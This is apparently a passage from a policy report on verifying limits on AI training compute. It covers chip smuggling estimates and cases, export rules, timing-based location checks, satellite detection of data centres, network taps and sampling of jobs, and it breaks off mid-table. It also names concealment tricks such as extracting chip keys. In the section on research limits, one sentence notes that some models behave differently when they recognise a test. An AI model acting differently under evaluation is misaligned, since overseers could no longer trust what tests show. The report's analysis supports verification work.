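Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started with the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It allowed for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then added an estimate for undetected smuggling. The second started with dealers in China. Reporters for two American newspapers had each found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for each dealer's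 yearly sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then allowed for chips that bypass dealers.

The table shows both results beside two earlier estimates, one by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and one by the newsletter ChinaTalk. The figures come from Epoch AI's comparison.

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
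| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diverted chips | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from dealers | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree partly because they share methods. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure to 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS approach to counting dealers' sales.

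The calculation from diverted chips also depends on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the reported H100-equivalents did reach China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and two million at a rate of 10%. An inspectorate can't use the result to judge how good investigators are at finding smugglers, because the calculation assumes a detection rate. The dealers' sales provide a partial check, but the estimate based on them has an even wider range.

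Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers advertise and reporters can ask them for prices. This resembles the tuna case, where auction records exposed the overcatch because crews had to sell their fish. A government hiding chips from treaty inspectors would have good reason to keep them off the open market, so this evidence would probably disappear.

### How smuggling schemes came to light

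Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. The charges were brought in March 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023. A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial in March 2027.

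According to the indictment, the servers went to a company that passed most of them to China through brokers. The company had neither the space to store the servers it was ordering nor the capacity to use them. The indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China, all in April and May 2025, so the total is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department had put shipments to the company on hold long before the charges became public.

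Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that surveillance footage allegedly shows Sun and a co-conspirator using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers, which they put on dummy servers to deceive inspectors. This matters for any system based on serial numbers, because an inspector who checked the labels against a list would have found nothing wrong.

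The other large case began with a gap between imports and stocks. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but that Nvidia's own checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 processors unexplained. UN inspectors also compared imports with stocks when they looked for Iraq's missing growth medium. As in Iraq, the gap does not show what happened to the missing goods, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the processors reached China.

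BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled in a China chip and spy* (2026) reports that federal investigators were examining Megaspeed by October 2025. Its timeline also covers social contacts between Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and a businesswoman later linked to Megaspeed. Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang was stepping down, amid a wider controversy over the company's business in China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, traced Megaspeed's ownership through corporate records and found owners who may have ties to China.

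Smaller schemes would also matter under a strict limit. A plea deal by the company Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. At the chip speed used earlier, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days. In another case, prosecutors allege that 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, were diverted through a company called Janford Realtor. Those chips have the computing power of about 126 H100s and would need seven or eight months to perform the same number of operations.

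Some smugglers passed an inspection or had reason to expect one. A broker who called himself William arranged an order for 2,400 H100s, which was big enough for Nvidia to require an on-site visit to check that the buyer had installed them properly. Epoch AI still lists all 2,400 as diverted. A visit can establish where equipment is at the time, but the owner can move it afterwards.

Public records reveal only a small part of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS searched customs data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The alleged Supermicro scheme was more than 180 times as large by value. Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in the six months to January 2026, according to Chinese procurement records. C4ADS warns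 that its totals are almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips that the documents named.

American investigators track a few shipments more directly. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* describes how the authorities secretly placed trackers in cargo they already considered likely to end up in China. These devices help prove a suspicion, but only if investigators first choose the right shipment.

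The charges in the Supermicro case came nearly two and a half years after the scheme's alleged start. That is less than half the six-year median lag for the treaty violations, but the chip restrictions are too recent for any lag to have reached six years.

### American rules in late 2026

The Commerce Department has responded by extending its export controls to more countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau considers diversion from those countries unusually likely. Shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

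The rule also covers chips that never cross China's border. Chinese companies could generally rent computing power abroad legally, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out such rentals. Overseas data centres must now obtain a licence if they supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters. Those that already do so have 90 days to comply. The rule gives chip factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an advanced processor is exempt from control, which makes it harder to place the kind of order that Huawei allegedly placed at TSMC.

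Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that the draft would accept inspections, location signals or statements from the companies. Statements would be by far the weakest evidence because the companies would be reporting on themselves, as Japanese captains did when they recorded their catch in logbooks.

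On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three of them. One would ban the sale of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series to China for at least 18 months. The government currently allows sales of the older H200 case by case.

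### Timing a chip's reply

A location check works because no signal can travel faster than light. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity, produced with a secret key stored inside it. The server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to go both ways, so if the exchange takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 100 × t km away.

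A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server that quickly cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance, because cables take indirect routes and equipment along the way adds delay.

A slow reply shows much less, because the chip may be far away or it may be next door on a congested network. A smuggler can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't prove that a chip is somewhere else. Satellite navigation has other weaknesses. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

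Timing must be more precise near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in well under 2 milliseconds to show that a chip was not in China. A treaty between the United States and China would be even harder to verify this way, because each country would keep most of its chips at home. A check accurate to 1,000 km could confirm that a chip was still in eastern China, but could not distinguish a declared data centre from an undeclared one in the next city. To place a chip within 50 km, the server would need a reply in half a millisecond, so there would have to be trusted servers close to every declared site.

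The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *Tracking AI Chips* compares methods by their accuracy, their security, how well their results can be verified and whether inspectors can repeat them. Timed replies and physical inspections did best, ahead of video inspections, having owners post chips back for examination, and ordinary inventory software.

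CSET recommends a central system that checks chips' locations by timing their replies to servers, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. One body would keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent operator would run the servers. CSET expects the system to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that supporters have largely neglected.

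Cost is one point of disagreement. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". The two assessments may differ partly because CSET would add physical inspections, which require staff and travel.

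The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the proposed tracking requirements are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reports that Nvidia representatives had privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

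A more technical weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key inside it, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A smuggler could then leave a device holding the key near the server, where it would answer for a chip in another country. This would be an electronic version of the swapped stickers. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences from manufacturing instead of by a stored key. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

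Some chips will stop responding to location checks because of faults, repairs or scrapping, and a state could hide diverted chips among them. If inspectors registered a million chips and 2% stopped responding each year, they would have 20,000 to account for, and several thousand of those could have been diverted. To prevent this, the agreement would have to require owners to present every unresponsive chip for inspection. Location checks also can't find chips that were never registered, including older stock that a state left out of its first declaration.

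Even a correct location does not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which might serve an American company's customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Finding out who is using the chip requires checks on the computing itself.

### Finding the buildings

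Researchers know who owns most AI chips but not where most of them are. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures for 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them (78%) to an owner, but its catalogue of data centres accounted for only about three million (15%).

Of the 4.5 million chips without a specific owner in the data, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if chips with a known owner are not hidden, but a state could also cheat with chips known to belong to one of its telecoms companies if nobody knew which building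 they were in.

The 15% figure dates from November 2025, and the catalogue has grown since then. By late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 sites, whose computing equipment could together draw 15.1 gigawatts. The largest by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, and the five largest together had about 4.4 million. Manufacturers have also been delivering more chips, so the catalogue's growth does not show that researchers are finding a larger share of the world's total.

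Epoch AI's researchers begin with news reports, existing databases and company documents, then study building permits and satellite images. Cooling equipment is their most useful clue. Powerful chips give off so much heat that the coolers usually stand outside the building or on its roof, where researchers can count and measure the fans. They use these figures to estimate the site's power, then use the power to estimate its computing capacity.

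These estimates are rough. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the true cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. Epoch AI also says that many sites below 100 megawatts may be too obscure to find and could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Even for sites it has analysed well, Epoch AI may not know which company is using the chips.

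Analysts can use satellite images to check what owners say. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with the companies' announcements, and found that construction did not always match the announced timetables. In images with a resolution of 50 cm or better, an analyst can look for a very large, pale, flat-roofed hall with an electrical substation and rows of backup generators. A similar hall surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

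FAS focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in ordinary buildings in towns. Its report cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that satellite images show little about the number or type of chips inside a data centre. FAS agrees that satellites cannot see chips through a roof, but considers the images good enough for broad estimates of capacity.

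The price of commercial satellite images limits private researchers. Images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. One set covering all of China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost at least $144 million, and finding new construction takes repeated images. Governments with their own satellites are limited instead by how many buildings their analysts can examine.

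Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) identifies data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are too few to show that the classifier can't recognise small data centres. If it could recognise half of them, it would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their main dividing line, at 10 megawatts or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, relies on this one analysis.

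### Why smaller sites blend in

Detection should also get harder at about that size for physical reasons. The table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of how a data centre looks from outside as it shrinks.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power use | Typical cooling | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of its size |
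| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Small outdoor air-conditioning units | Ordinary commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it stands out because it needs a lot of cooling for its size. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. An analyst who sees an array of towers beside a small building therefore has good reason to look more closely.

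A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers, because they make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. It uses air-cooled chillers instead, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad, like those at many hospitals and offices. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its outdoor cooling units are like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

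Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller data centres. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, the largest of which can draw 500 megawatts. Estimates of the number of data centres worldwide range from 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and from 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. A hidden 100-kilowatt site would be one of millions of commercial customers with a similar load.

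An inspector also needs the electricity company's help to see these records, and a state can avoid the grid by generating its own power. This would no longer look strange, since Colossus 2 started with gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. But turbines can be visible from above, so a site that avoids the electricity records may be easier to recognise in images.

How much it matters if satellites miss sites below 10 megawatts depends on the treaty's compute limit. A site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the limit in the loosest proposals. Satellites that reliably found every site above 10 megawatts would therefore help a lot in enforcing those proposals, unless a state split the work between many smaller sites. They would help little in enforcing the strictest limit, 10^24 FLOP, because a much smaller site could exceed it within weeks.

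### Sites that were not hiding

Nearly all of these results come from data centres whose owners had no reason to disguise them. Epoch AI relies on permits and company announcements to decide where to look, and a government would not publish these for a secret site. Most of the sites Epoch AI covers are in the United States, where such documents are often public.

Even so, 15% would be a misleading estimate of the chance of finding a hidden site. Epoch AI set out to catalogue only the largest and most visible data centres, and a larger search would have found more chips. Intelligence agencies also have sources that private researchers lack. Clymer's perfect score above 10 megawatts could mislead in the opposite direction, because it measures how well software recognises data centres that are not disguised.

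Other sensors also have limits. Aircraft and drones can photograph the sides of a building and details a few centimetres across, but a state can close its airspace. Intercepting a site's outside connections may reveal little, because the heavy traffic between chips during training stays on the internal network. Vibration sensors can pick up underground cooling machinery, but someone has to place them near the machinery, and the operator can dampen the vibrations.

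Koopmanschap and Barten think data centres with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is concealing them, but they do not think inspectors could rule out a hidden one of that size.

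## Checking what declared data centres compute

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they still have to find out whether its chips are running models for customers or training a forbidden model. Researchers have designed several ways to check but have tested only parts of them.

### From training records to network taps

Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential early scheme in his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from Google DeepMind). Each chip would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's behaviour. The operator would keep a record of the training run, with its data, settings and regular snapshots of the model.

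An inspector would read the logs of a sample of chips and ask the operator to match each fingerprint to a declared run. To check whether the record was genuine, the inspector would start from one snapshot, repeat the recorded steps and compare the result with the next snapshot. Repeating a few short stretches takes far less computing than repeating the whole run.

Shavit's scheme depends on chips logging their own work accurately, which is hard to ensure when they are in a rival's building. Newer designs record the traffic on the cables instead. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes this approach in detail. It is a working draft that Cankaya wrote for MIRI, and he invites experts to find mistakes in it.

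The approach relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Anyone with the data can recompute its hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash. Changing a single character of the data produces a different hash. The procedure has six steps.

1. A splitter on each cable copies the light that passes in and out of a cluster. A simple device, the network tap, computes a hash of each small batch of traffic.
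2. The inspector receives only the hashes. Another splitter sends the same stream to the operator, who can confirm that it contains nothing else.
3. The operator stores the original traffic and writes a manifest that explains it, for example as an answer to a customer or a file download.
4. At any later time, the inspector picks some hashes at random and asks the operator to account for them.
5. The operator feeds the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data centre. Computers there check the data against the hashes, re-run the declared job, compare the outputs and look for forbidden work.
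6. The facility releases a short result in an agreed format. The data stays on the site.

After the second step, the operator can't substitute innocent data, because its hash wouldn't match the one the inspector already holds. If the operator can't produce matching data, it fails the check outright. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different output, either the declaration is false or the equipment has malfunctioned, and the parties have to investigate.

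Neither government would trust the other's computers to re-run the computations. Cankaya therefore proposes putting at least three separate systems in the sealed facility, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All three would receive the same data, and nothing would leave the facility unless their results agreed.

This arrangement does not require a chip that both sides trust, which may be impossible to build. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits for an examiner to find. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices. In Cankaya's design, the parts that both sides must be able to inspect are similarly simple, such as splitters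 made of fused glass fibre.

### How many jobs to check

Inspectors can re-run a random sample of jobs rather than all of them. If a share p of the jobs is false and inspectors check n jobs, the chance of picking at least one false job is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 1% of jobs false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Jobs checked | Chance of picking a false one if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
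|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of jobs does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well on a billion jobs as on a million if the same share of the work breaks the limit. But the same violation makes up a smaller share of the work at a larger site. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the 1,000 that could reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month would do 1% of the computing, and 300 checks that month would have a 95% chance of including some of it. In a data centre the size of Colossus 2, they would do about 0.09%, and the inspector would need about 3,300 checks for the same chance.

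This arithmetic works only if inspectors sample jobs in proportion to the computing they use. If every job were equally likely to be picked, a whole training run might count as one job among millions.

Frequent sampling also shortens the time to detection. If 1% of jobs were false, an inspector checking ten a day would pick a false one after ten days on average, soon enough to interrupt a month-long training run.

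### Recognising a false job

The calculation assumes that an inspector who picks a false job will recognise it. If the inspector recognises a false job only with probability r, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − rp)^n. With r at 10%, 300 checks detect a 1% violation only 26% of the time. If false jobs look exactly like genuine ones, no number of checks will find them.

One way to check a declared job is to re-run it and see whether the output matches. Even an honest job can fail to match, because chips round off numbers as they add them, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If 1% of honest jobs failed to match, an inspector who made 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch at a data centre that had done nothing wrong.

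Cankaya proposes that the operator record everything that affects the rounding, including the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment while a model is answering questions. DiFR, a different approach, accepts small differences and tests statistically whether the output is close enough to the declared one.

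A job can also match its declaration and still break the rules. If the agreement lists approved models, it is easy to check whether a model is on the list, but much harder to decide whether an approved model was used for a forbidden project, or whether an unfamiliar program amounts to training. Cankaya suggests using AI systems as inspectors inside the sealed facility, but they would have to resist attempts to mislead them.

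The parties can recheck stored records years later with better software, so a cheat would have to worry about future detection methods as well as present ones. That risk may deter some violations, but detection years later would come too late to stop anyone from using the forbidden model.

Cankaya also warns that governments could undermine the system by treating every fault as cheating, because false alarms would destroy the agreement, or by excusing every fault, which would let a cheat blame the equipment. He proposes that the parties measure normal error rates in advance and agree on how to investigate a mismatch, but he does not specify the investigation procedure.

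### Watching what leaves the site

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the taps where a data centre connects to the outside world. The taps are meant to stop the results of forbidden computing from leaving the site unrecorded, though they would not directly prevent the computing itself. Harack and colleagues have a similar idea, which they call a digital perimeter.

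Arms control has a precedent for checking what a factory produces without running its production line or learning everything about it. Under the 1987 missile treaty, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years. They watched every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile, while the factory went on making the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar-looking stage. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in the same way.

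Moving a missile takes a large vehicle, but a trained model can leave a data centre on a few hard drives or as a signal. Guards have to make sure all network traffic passes through the taps and nobody carries equipment out. Inspectors also have to limit radio signals, sound and fluctuations in the power supply, any of which could carry information.

Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 250 years to leak out, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. The taps could therefore prevent a large model from leaking much more reliably than a short answer the model had produced.

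The inspector's own equipment has to meet a stricter standard, because even a few leaked bits could reveal something valuable about the operator's models or customers. That standard is easier to meet in the sealed facility, which might be only three racks of servers, than across a whole data centre.

Training is also harder to enclose with taps than everyday use. A group of a few hundred chips can answer customers' questions while exchanging little data with the rest of the site, so inspectors could place taps around just that group. A training run may use the entire cluster. Inspectors would then have to enclose the whole cluster or tap its internal network, which carries far more traffic.

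### Test results so far

The individual parts have a better record than the complete system. Stock exchanges already tap their networks, and Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to record and time traffic in Frankfurt. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, such equipment can handle 800 gigabits per second or more, and mid-range programmable chips can compute hashes at that speed. But the exchange's devices do not have to withstand attacks by a hostile government that owns the network.

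Researchers at Rice University used a programmable switch to remove hidden messages from the timing and headers of network traffic. A treaty would probably need a simpler device with its functions fixed in hardware, which nobody had built when Cankaya wrote. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* compares the speed of hashing traffic on ordinary processors and on specialised network hardware, but doesn't measure how often the system would catch a cheat.

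To make exact re-running possible, Cankaya wrote software that reproduces the rounding errors of one small language model, Qwen3 4B. The software is a proof of concept, and he has not made it efficient. Some companies already set up their computing to give identical results every time. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports that this slows its computing by about 5%.

Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the sealed facility. They would let an operator prove mathematically that a declared model produced a given output, without revealing the model. In a test of a system called zkLLM, a single A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over about 2,000 words or word fragments. The pass itself would take such a chip a fraction of a second, so the proof took thousands of times longer. An operator could not practically prove every job this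 way, but it could prove a sample, since 300 such proofs would occupy one chip for less than three days. However, the leading models are much larger, and zkLLM does not hide a model's basic structure.

Engineers are also trying to wipe the memory of a whole rack and prove that nothing remains, so that a forbidden training run would lose its progress. Cankaya estimates that wiping would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives. In a first test by Amodo, the wipe reportedly took about a day and seems to have missed more than 100 terabytes.

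Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects that combine several parts of a verification system. The first is a pilot that Amodo is building on a rack of Nvidia H200s, with network taps and DiFR. The second is a test site with H100 servers run by Lucid Computing, a startup, where a government-funded team of attackers has authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo presents both as work in progress and gives no detection rates.

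The field is growing quickly. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met that May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access. In July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for this purpose. Cankaya's complete design has not yet been built, so nobody knows how often it would catch a state determined to cheat.

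### Alternatives to taps

The table compares taps with the other ways to check or restrict known chips. The cost target for taps comes from Cankaya, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| Method | Readiness | Cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps and re-running | Parts exist, complete system does not | Target of under 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1% | Tests of parts, pilots under way |
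| Monitoring built into chips | Some features on sale, none that rivals could both trust | New chips, which take years to develop | Research on weaknesses |
| Limits on connections between chips | Needs new equipment and software | Little lost for everyday use, in theory | Few tests at large scale |
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Available now | Mostly staff | Decades of use in other industries |
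| Audited compute-use disclosures | Reports could start soon, reliable checks need better tools | Mostly staff | None on AI at this scale |
| Switching chips off | Available now | All the lawful work the chips would have done | No new technology to test |

Monitoring built into chips would measure the computing directly. Cankaya and colleagues list protected areas inside processors, small added chips that watch the memory, and sealed enclosures that show signs of tampering. They cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Nobody can repair a flaw introduced at those stages once the chip is in use. The millions of chips that companies already own would lack any new security features.

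Making forbidden training impractical may be simpler than detecting it. Scher's (2025) overview of verification methods discusses doing this by limiting the bandwidth between chips. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging large updates, while chips that answer questions mostly exchange text. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, an update of a trillion weights would take more than a day to leave it, whereas ordinary training shares updates within seconds. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which weakens this approach, and they have little data on how well these methods work across thousands of racks.

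The American nuclear regulator has stationed resident inspectors full-time at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. In a data centre, resident inspectors could count chips, check cables and see who enters, but they couldn't see what the chips were calculating. They would also need to protect taps and sealed facilities, because Cankaya does not expect seals alone to stop a capable state from tampering.

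Stationing thirty inspectors at each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue, as at Votkinsk, would take 2,880 people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. At the top of that range, paying the teams would cost about $375 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of the data centres. Hiring might be a bigger problem, since senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

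Audits of how companies use their compute could begin without a treaty. In the scheme Lifland proposed in November 2026, auditors would have to establish that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports, and that the company has no computing they can't see. A company could defeat the audit by misleading them on either point. Lifland thinks even a rule that only delayed a company's internal use of a new model would need such audits.

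Disclosures are better suited to checking a limit on the share of computing used for an activity than a strict limit on the total amount. Suppose that a company with a million H100-equivalents may spend 10% of its computing on AI research, and that auditors can measure this share to within one percentage point. That margin of error would be acceptable if the aim were to slow the company down. But one percentage point is 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

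If the chips are switched off, inspectors do not have to interpret what the chips are computing. Inspectors can instead check the power supply, confirm that the halls are cold, seal the equipment, and return to make sure that nobody has moved it.

At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost roughly $310 million. If they stay useful for five years, leaving them idle wastes about $60 million a year, not counting the services they would have provided. Under Cankaya's target, a tap system for the same chips would cost at most about $31 million, roughly what half a year of idleness wastes. If the target is realistic, governments have a strong financial reason to finish developing the taps, but nobody has yet met it in practice.

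### Checking limits on research

Some proposals would limit research as well as training. Lifland warns that if only training were limited, better methods could accumulate unused, then cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumed. A rival could also steal those methods before then. But limits on research are much harder to verify.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) finds that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that used less than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that much computing in less than four days, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Even the 16-chip cap in MIRI's draft treaty would allow a cluster that small.

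Many ideas that work in small experiments, however, fail in large ones. To learn whether a method will improve a leading model, researchers eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. There are also fairly few of these researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to work at the frontier.

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. Eight concern secret projects, twelve concern declared organisations, five concern the use of known chips and three concern the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, support compliance without really verifying it.

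Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could copy these rewards and offer asylum to informants' families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at chemical sites.

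At declared companies, AI systems could read all the code and alert human inspectors only when they found something suspicious. Companies could register research plans in advance, and several employees from different divisions could sign statements that no forbidden work was taking place. Scher thinks such statements would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent cheat. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared research and computing did not explain. An unexplained improvement could justify an investigation but would not prove a violation, because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model should be, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

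Checks on known chips could catch some research that began elsewhere. A group might develop a method on a small secret cluster and then need a large monitored one to use it fully. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large training run, they could ask where an unfamiliar method had come from. This would not help if the group also had a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

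Governments could quickly start using whistleblower schemes, interviews, intelligence and signed statements, but most checks on how chips are used still need substantial research. Scher estimates informally that making AI research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

AI systems may soon do most AI research, which would change what inspectors have to look for. A secret project would then need fewer people who might reveal it, and anyone with enough chips could run copies of the AI researchers. But closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists. Scher warns that governments could misuse several of the 28 mechanisms to spy on their citizens, repress opponents or suppress legitimate research.

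## The proposed mechanisms set against the historical methods of concealment

The table lists the five methods of concealment with their historical precedents and the mechanisms proposed for a compute limit. Most of those mechanisms do not exist yet, so the comparison is a thought experiment. The verdicts are judgements, and someone who weighed the same history differently could reasonably change several of them.

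| Method | Historical model | Compute counterpart | Would probably catch it | Would probably miss it | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted goods | Libya's centrifuge parts, Iraq's growth medium | Chips sold to a declared data centre that end up elsewhere | Production tracking with repeated visits | Lists of serial numbers, network taps | Whether tracking covers every factory and continues after delivery |
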